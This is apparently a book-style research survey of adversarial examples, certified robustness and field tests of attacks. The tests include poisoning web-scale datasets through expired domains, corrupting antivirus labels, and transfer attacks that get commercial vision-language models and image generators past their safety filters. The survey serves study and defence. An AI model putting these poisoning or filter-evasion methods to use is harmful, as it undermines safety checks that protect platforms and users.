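The explanation with the most direct evidence from real images comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and that ordinary training uses any pattern that helps. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f(x)$ with an average of zero is useful if

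$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

An adversarial example reverses the features that are useful but not robust, and a person who never relied on them sees no difference.

Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label, then altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. To a person, nearly all the labels in the resulting dataset look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on this dataset classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The patterns added by these alterations must therefore also occur in ordinary images.

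One objection is that the alterations might also contain traces of features that people do use. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving every image in a class the same wrong label. For example, if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the dogs in the test set as cats. A network trained this way still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

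Ilyas and colleagues also used their explanation to account for transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Of the five network designs they trained on the relabelled images, those that learned most were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made on another network. This fits the explanation, but five designs are a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out other causes of adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one set of weights. Both these bugs and adversarial examples that exploit predictive features in the data probably exist. A developer can't remove the feature-based examples just by training the same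 model more carefully on the same data.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label changes its average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the weak features look as if they came from the other class.

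The proof is short. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those. On the rest, it must trust the weak features over the strong one. Now the attacker takes an input whose strong feature is correct and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so the classifier gives the wrong answer at least four times in five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean accuracy is $a$, then

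$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-a).$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training of a support vector machine produces one that scores over 99% without the attack and under 1% with it. Collecting more data doesn't help, because even the most accurate possible classifier is vulnerable.

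It is unknown whether photographs have the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Bunzel's comparison found that robust models lose accuracy in practice, but poor training methods or too little data could also cause that. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a vulnerable one.

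### Robust learning needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that follow normal distributions. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and which class has the +1 can differ between features. A learner can build a linear classifier from a single sample by multiplying the sample by its label (+1 or −1) and using the result as the weights. On new inputs, the margin for the correct class averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

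However, most of each weight is noise. The weights' absolute values add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who changes every feature by 0.25 lowers the margin by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong roughly half the time. Averaging four samples halves the noise. The same attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the classifier withstands it more than 99.9% of the time.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed for robust learning in this setting grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, even though one sample is enough for ordinary accuracy. No learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a factor of about $\log d$.

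The result depends on the kind of data. When every clean feature is exactly +1 or −1, a linear classifier again needs many more samples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not. An attacker who can change each value by less than 1 can't change the rounded input. In the rounding defence described earlier, many feature values lay close to a rounding threshold, so rounding only hid the gradients. MNIST digits are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network made them much easier to classify robustly. A method that works on MNIST may therefore fail on colour photographs.

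On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that was completely robust on its training images but only 47% accurate on test images under attack. The later gains from millions of synthetic images support their view that too little data was a large part of the problem, but don't establish that the $\sqrt{d}$ rule applies to photographs.

### Geometry in many dimensions

Adversarial examples might also follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, where a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 500-dimensional spheres and found no errors among 20 million random points. Yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was only 0.18.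 For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. A region that covers 1% of the surface therefore comes close to most of the other 99%, whatever its shape. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to an error in $n$ dimensions is at most about

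$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction $q$ of a normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

The bound no longer applies if the classifier makes no errors, which is possible on this dataset. A simpler network that squares its inputs reached a perfect solution with unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is nearly perfect on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data.

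Gilmer and colleagues checked whether geometry alone could explain adversarial examples on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry of the data required.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to any distribution of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, relative to images spread evenly over all possible pixel values. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to that class, then a random image from it is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of an error with probability at least

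$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If $U = 1$, which means that the images are random static, the bound is over 99.9% at a distance of 1. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image instead varies evenly over half its possible range, then $U = 2^{3072}$, and the bound gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18. That is roughly ten times the distance produced by changing every value by 8/255. Real photographs are probably far more concentrated than this.

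Higher resolution alone doesn't make images harder to protect. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by repeating each pixel and proved that the best possible robustness grows in proportion to the image's width. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning rather than a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

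A classifier may also be vulnerable because the computation available to train it is limited. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) cites artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learning algorithm can find it. In another artificial task, digital signatures protect a classifier against every efficient attacker, although an attacker with unlimited computing power could always defeat it.

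### How far the human example goes

People still recognise most photographs after changes of 8/255. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, infers from this that some efficient natural process for classifying photographs robustly must exist. That conclusion contradicts any claim that small changes must defeat every possible image classifier.

People's robustness to adversarial examples doesn't contradict the theorems showing that, in some settings, robustness lowers accuracy or requires more training data. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile patterns that models use. People also see far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images while learning to recognise objects, so their robustness isn't evidence that a small dataset is enough to train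 a robust model.

Human robustness is also hard to measure. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a person's visual system, so they usually show people images designed to fool a model. Some of these images also fooled people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of them, so people may notice some of the patterns that models rely on.

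Human performance is a reason to believe that robust classifiers can exist, but mainly for images, sound and language. People can't classify a program file or a record of network traffic at a glance, so there is no similar reason to believe that a robust malware detector exists.

### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, ignoring computing time and a factor of two in the allowed perturbation size. Many researchers had hoped that detection would be easier. In Tramèr's proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance $\varepsilon$.

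Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and use that input's class.

Suppose an attacker has moved a dog photo by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search will find an accepted input, because the original photo is close enough. Anything it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and the detector never accepts an input that close under a wrong class, so the answer is "dog". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

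The search is usually impractical for a neural network, so it doesn't give developers a usable classifier, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, so even a slow classifier with record robustness would be a major breakthrough.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector may reject many clean images, so its clean accuracy can fall to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

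The theorem gives a way to check whether a detector's reported robust accuracy is plausible, by comparing it with the best classifier's robust accuracy at half the attack budget. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. A detector with 90% at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best known. One detector's reported robust accuracy of 75% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%.

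The tests in most of these papers used only fixed attacks, so weak testing is a much more likely explanation than a series of unnoticed breakthroughs. A detector can also pass the check and still be weak. Roth and others' detector was one of the two that passed, though Tramèr and his co-authors had already broken it in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks.

By Tramèr's method, the results of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier at 8/255 imply a classifier with no more than about 42% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is entirely believable.

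*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 84% to 90% detection under adaptive attacks on three datasets, including CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the detector's design but not the secret string of bits it uses. Tramèr's theorem concerns the worst input for a given detector, even if an attacker could find that input only by knowing the string, so the reported figures can't be compared directly with that worst case. If the detector is secure only while the string stays secret, researchers should also test what happens when it leaks.

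The theorem requires a true measure of distance, so it doesn't apply to patches, whose size researchers usually define by area. It also doesn't cover tasks that are hard only because computing power is limited.

### Results from cryptography

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite the attack. Their defender and attacker both have limited computing power. For classification, they proved that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers, they constructed a case in which mitigation is possible and detection is not. This second proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

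In a revised version of the paper, Gluch and colleagues describe a similar generative task. Inputs are stages of a long calculation, some of them encrypted, and a correct answer is any stage far enough past the input. An attacker can feed a model its own answers until it fails, then encrypt the stage at which it failed. The defender can't tell that this input is unusually hard, because the encryption hides how far the calculation has got. But after receiving the input, the defender can continue the calculation on the encrypted data and reach a correct answer.

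When two classifiers disagree about an input, the disagreement is a warning sign, because each input has only one correct label and at least one of the models must be wrong. In a generative task, two different answers may both be correct.

Gluch and colleagues also proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that works on all defenders, provided the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources. Unlike Tramèr, they let the attacker submit any input, however different from a real one. The guarantees are weak. In one setting, the attack makes defenders err on at least 21% of inputs while changing their alarm rate by at most 2 percentage points. The alternative is a defence that either keeps errors to at most 54% or changes the alarm rate by at least 0.1 percentage points.

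One constructed task has a universal attack. Each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the encrypted bit is the correct label. In natural inputs the visible bit matches the label, so a classifier can just read it. An attacker sets the visible bit at random. Without the decryption key, no efficient defender can classify the attacker's inputs better than by guessing, or tell them from natural ones. The task is highly artificial, but it proves that neither detection nor mitigation is always possible.

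Goldwasser and others have shown that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it, when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical structure such as a linear function. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also proves that if the correct answers have no structure, repairing a suspect model through its outputs is no more efficient than learning the task again.

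### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify the predictions of almost any classifier. It resembles the noisy-label defence for training data, but the noise goes into the input at the time of use:

1. Choose a noise level $s$ and make many copies of the input, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy and take the most common class as the prediction.
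3. Use the vote to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the prediction for every change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64.

The formula comes from asking how quickly an attacker could reduce the winning class's probability. Moving the input by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. The probability then falls to

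$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. In the example, a move of 0.4 could reduce the probability from 90% to about 68%, so the class still wins. The probability reaches one half at a move of 0.64. The proof needs no knowledge of what happens inside the classifier.

A defender can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies and allows a failure probability of 0.1%. Even if the classifier assigns all 10,000 copies to the same class, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.9993, which limits $R$ to 1.60 when $s = 0.5$. With 100 copies, the limit would be 0.75.

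These distances are small compared with the usual attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, a certificate of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to every pixel value. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, which 10,000 copies can't provide at $s = 0.5$. More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture. *CEAR* (2026) reports that, for several smoothing methods, certified accuracy starts lower with more noise but falls more slowly as the radius grows.

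The developer can reduce this loss of accuracy by training the classifier on noisy images or by removing the noise first. In a method that Carlini and others introduced in 2023, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The method resembles the purification defences described earlier, but its vote comes with a proof. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* builds on this method and uses another network to choose the noise level for each input, so a single system can do well at both small and large radii.

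Measured robustness can be much higher than certified robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 59% to 82% for a classifier of network traffic, while the classifier withstood a transfer attack on 91% to 100% of inputs. Part of the gap arises because the measured figures count only inputs that the classifier originally got right. A stronger attack might also have succeeded more often.

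### Bound propagation and exact verification

Interval bound propagation certifies an ordinary network without noise or voting. It starts with the range of values that each pixel could take under attack and calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, and the input ranges have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output ranges have

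$$\text{midpoints } Wc+b \quad\text{and}\quad \text{half-widths } |W|\,r.$$

For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 has the value 0.7. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the value must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The prediction is certified if, at the network's output, the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

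Interval propagation takes about as long as two ordinary predictions, but the ranges it gives can be far too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't account for the two units always being equal. These errors build up over many layers. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Related methods track linear relationships between units, which gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

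Exact verification gives a definite answer for a given network and budget. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a solver can find the worst input exactly. The verifier has to account for every combination of on and off units that an attacker could produce, and 30 undecided units could allow over a billion. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but the problem is NP-hard in general, so exact verification is practical mainly for small networks or ones trained to be easy to verify.

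### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tested ordinary Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,021 test images for CIFAR-10 models. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network around each input. The table compares these results, in percentages, with those of Carlini and others, an older ImageNet method, and a bound-propagation result from 2020.

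| Method | Dataset | Budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing | CIFAR-10.1 | $\ell_2$ of 0.3 | 39.1 |
| Gaussian smoothing | CIFAR-10.1 | $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 24.0 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | about 65 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | ImageNet | $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 71 |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ of 0.5 | 84.3 |
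| Laplace-bridged smoothing | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_1$ of 3.0 | 76.1 |
| Older Laplace smoothing | ImageNet | $\ell_1$ of 0.5 | 42.8 |
| Older Laplace smoothing | ImageNet | $\ell_1$ of 3.0 | 10.4 |
| Bound propagation | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 33 |

The rows with different budgets aren't comparable. An $\ell_1$ limit restricts the sum of all changes, so a limit of 3 allows an attacker to turn at most three pixel values from black to white. An $\ell_2$ limit of 3 would allow nine. The two diffusion-model results are also less comparable than they look, because an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over a whole image is about 2.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3/255 on a typical ImageNet input, which has 49 times as many values.

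The Laplace-bridged results are much higher than earlier $\ell_1$ results, the best of which certified 29.2% at a limit of 3. But a network is only approximately linear around an input, so the strength of these certificates depends on how well the method accounts for the approximation error. The bound-propagation result has no such uncertainty. It is also the only one in the table at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, where the best adversarially trained models reach over 70% in attack tests. Newer bound-propagation methods have improved on 33%, but their results are still far below those of the attack tests.

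Smoothing takes a lot of computation because every certified prediction requires thousands of runs. For CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* passes each of 10,000 copies of an image through a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Its CIFAR-10.1 test took 1,636 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.8 seconds per image, including the time for several alternative certificates. At that rate, one processor would take about 94 days to certify 10 million images. Laplace-bridged smoothing is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. A service can also use fewer copies when it needs only a prediction, but it can't run the underlying classifier once and rely on the certificate, because the certificate covers only the result of the vote.

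## Researchers' tests on products and data pipelines in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the fabricated samples into the training data themselves and passed altered inputs straight to the model. An outside attacker has to use channels open to the public, and a product may do more with an input than classify it once. Several teams have tested how much these differences matter.

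### Expired domains in web datasets

The maintainers of many of the largest image datasets publish a web address and caption for each image rather than the image itself, because distributing the images would be expensive and could breach copyright or privacy. Developers download the images from the listed sites, sometimes years later. If a site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at the old address.

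In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much data an attacker could control this way. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets they studied. The figures in the last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images, millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
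|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

The same money tends to buy a larger share of the images in older datasets, but far more images in newer ones. It buys over 230,000 in LAION-2B-en, compared with about 190 in the older PubFig. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and 0.1% of it was already for sale at this price on the day of its release.

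The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes owners. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their servers returned only an error message, so nobody received a fabricated image. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone else had already carried out the attack, and found none.

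The researchers simulated the effect on their own computers with a CLIP model, which scores how well an image fits a caption and can classify images if the captions are class names. An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, so the researchers chose to replace images whose captions already named the target class. Replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, the attack made an image generator's safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe over 90% of the time. Both results come from a single training run.

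A thousand images is only 0.00025% of that dataset, a share 4,000 times smaller than in the gradient matching experiments on CIFAR-10, though it is twice as many images. The fabricated images also didn't have to match their captions, since 400 million pairs are too many to check by hand.

Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as a defence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If maintainers publish a hash for each image, a download program can discard every image that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted hashes, including LAION-400M, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. However, three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release did not include hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but only one of the six most popular download programs for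 each checked them.

Strict hash checking also discards a lot of good data. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so the check would have discarded 62% of the available images. A site changes a picture's hash when it resizes or recompresses the picture. A looser hash that tolerates small edits would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to match it. Neither kind of hash catches a fabricated image that was already online when the maintainers made the list.

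Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit that is live when a page is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used only public edit records to estimate that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They acknowledge that rate limits and account blocks would probably keep the actual share well below these figures. Delaying each snapshot by a day and then applying trusted moderators' corrections would remove about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

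### Antivirus labels

Strangers can influence both the samples and the labels in malware datasets. To test their attack on antivirus labels, Yang and colleagues altered malware so that antivirus engines labelled it benign, and altered harmless programs so that the engines labelled them malicious. The attack aims to make a detector trained on these labels misclassify the original programs. The attacker sees only the engines' labels and needs no knowledge of the detector.

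Most of the study is a simulation. Yang and colleagues ran 13 real antivirus engines on their own computers. They got single engines to relabel malware as benign 91% of the time by changing about nine bytes in every million. For ten of the engines, they also found byte patterns that got harmless programs relabelled as malware 86% of the time. Because the changes are so small, the detector then trains on files that are almost identical to the target but have the opposite label.

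They then combined the 13 engines into one labelling service, which labelled a file benign only if every engine did. They chose 60 targets, half of them malware, and trained eight detectors of six kinds on data that included fabricated samples for every target. With 100 samples per target, or 0.06% of the training data, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. With five, they misclassified 56.25%. The detectors' performance on other files hardly changed.

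The 0.06% figure understates the attacker's effort in this test. The samples for all 60 targets together made up 3.7% of the training data, so samples meant for one target may have helped with another. Yang and colleagues also attacked two programs one at a time, the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. All eight detectors misclassified both at the 0.06% budget. This suggests that the small budget is enough by itself, though they tested only two files this way.

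Six existing defences, including filters and a vote among models, did little to help. Even with the most effective one, the detectors misclassified 82.14% of the targets. The vote used only five models, so it could guarantee a prediction against at most two fabricated samples, and the attacker had 100 for each target.

On VirusTotal, which runs over 70 engines, Yang and colleagues tested only the labels. They submitted 30 altered harmless programs, and the average number of engines that flagged each one rose from 0 to 25.9. Developers commonly treat a file as malware if about ten or more engines flag it, so an outsider can get harmless software labelled as malicious. For 30 altered malware files, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far above that threshold, so getting malware labelled as benign has worked only in the simulation. Yang and colleagues estimate that covering all of VirusTotal's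 engines would mean changing only about 0.06% of a file, but the service's query limits kept them from trying.

The study also assumes that the victim collects the attacker's files, and nobody has tested this step. A developer who looks for near-duplicates might remove most of the fabricated samples, because the attack relies on many slight variations of the same program. Yang and colleagues recommend this check, along with recording where each file came from and running suspicious files to see what they do, but they didn't test how well any of these measures works.

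### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. It works as a classifier when a platform asks it whether a photo is authentic or breaks the platform's rules. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial examples built on public models would mislead commercial ones.

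The researchers used an ordinary transfer attack, with several public CLIP models as substitutes and usually a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used PGD to alter each image until its features in the substitute models resembled those of a different picture or phrase. The table shows the success rates in per cent, giving the lowest and highest where they tested several products.

| Test | Altered images | Products | Success rate |
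|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a public figure the name the attacker chose | 90 | 4 | 22.2 to 54.4 |
| Model fails to give the right name | 90 | 4 | 84.4 to 95.6 |
| Model calls a real historical photo fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5 to 100 |
| Image generator agrees to edit an explicit picture | 100 | 3 | 82 to 94 |
| Image generator agrees to a banned edit of a public figure | 100 | 1 | 86 |
| Image generator agrees to an edit it refuses for pictures of women | 100 | 1 | 81 |

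Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 22% to 100% across the identity and content-filter tests. The 100% is one image generator's rate on the 50 explicit pictures altered to resemble dolls. Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't in any of those tests, and GPT-5.4 took part only through its image generator, because both models normally refuse to name people in photos. In the test with historical photos, which used eight photos with five attempts each, Claude had the lowest rate, 37.5%, and GPT-5.4 had 67.5%. The two models didn't always refuse to name people. Given an altered screenshot of a newspaper article about an actor's death, both named a different celebrity in every attempt, even though the text gave the actor's name.

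The clearest evidence about ordinary classifiers comes from tests on two commercial services that detect explicit images. Both flagged the ten original pictures with an average confidence above 98%. Zhang and colleagues then made 100 altered versions whose features, as computed by the substitute models, resembled those of toy photos, and neither service flagged any of them. The image generators, which had rejected every original, usually produced cartoon versions of the altered pictures with the explicit content intact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check depends on the features the attack changes, while the generator reproduces the picture people see.

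With a budget of 4/255, the attack almost never made models give the name the attacker wanted. Readable text also helped the models resist it. When a photo was part of a news page, altering only the photo failed against every model, so the researchers had to alter the whole page. For photos of medicine boxes, they raised the budget to 32/255, and five of six models then repeatedly described an acne drug that causes birth defects as safe during pregnancy.

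Some of the noise is visible even at 8/255. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all described an original picture and its altered version as showing different people, but identified the manipulated one when asked directly. A product could run this check on every image, but the researchers tested it on very few pictures and did not test it against an attacker who expected it.

They also chose the pictures and targets by hand, which may have raised the success rates. A real attacker could do the same.

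### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Transfer attacks did much worse against cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 that read road signs with a camera. They used stickers designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign, made by applying each of three published methods to two public models. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, each run three times.

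The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations and worked every time in the other two, both times by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between research models. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. One of the two successful attacks used a method with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had previously fooled a commercial car with it.

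Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to sign memory. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To make the car see a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the attack has a probability $x$ of working at each of $m$ independent moments, the chances of success are

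$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{faking: } 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With five moments, a sticker that works 80% of the time at each moment hides the sign from the car on only 33% of approaches, while a fake sign that works 20% of the time at each moment is remembered on 67%. The formula may exaggerate this difference because it treats the moments as independent, and an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

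When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements on six research models, the hiding attacks' average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on real cars. They didn't test fake signs on the cars, so the prediction that fake-sign attacks are easier is based on the formula and on research models.

Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car that the stickers fooled has it. The cars' recognition models probably also differ from the public ones in ways that make attacks harder to transfer, but the manufacturers don't publish their models.

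The test conditions may have favoured the cars too. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave the camera up to 22 seconds to recognise the sign. At 35 mph it would have had about three. If memory matters as much as they think, hiding attacks should work better at normal speeds. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of 20. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but they count all the sales of five brands and tested only one model from each of four.

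A misread sign doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks that made a detector miss objects over 70% of the time could still have no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans the car's path. The paper also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road made automated lane-keeping systems leave their lane before a driver could react.

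### Why some products resisted

The difference between the cars and the vision-language models is probably due in part to how closely each resembles public models. Zhang and colleagues argue that their attack transfers because commercial models represent images much as CLIP does. When they optimised random noise to match a phrase about a celebrity smoking, a recognisable figure with a cigarette appeared. An attack that adds features of the target should work on any model that uses those features. The stickers seem to have depended more on the attacker's particular model.

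The vision-language models also received the exact pixels that the attacker had computed, whereas a car's camera records a printed sticker from changing distances and angles and in changing light.

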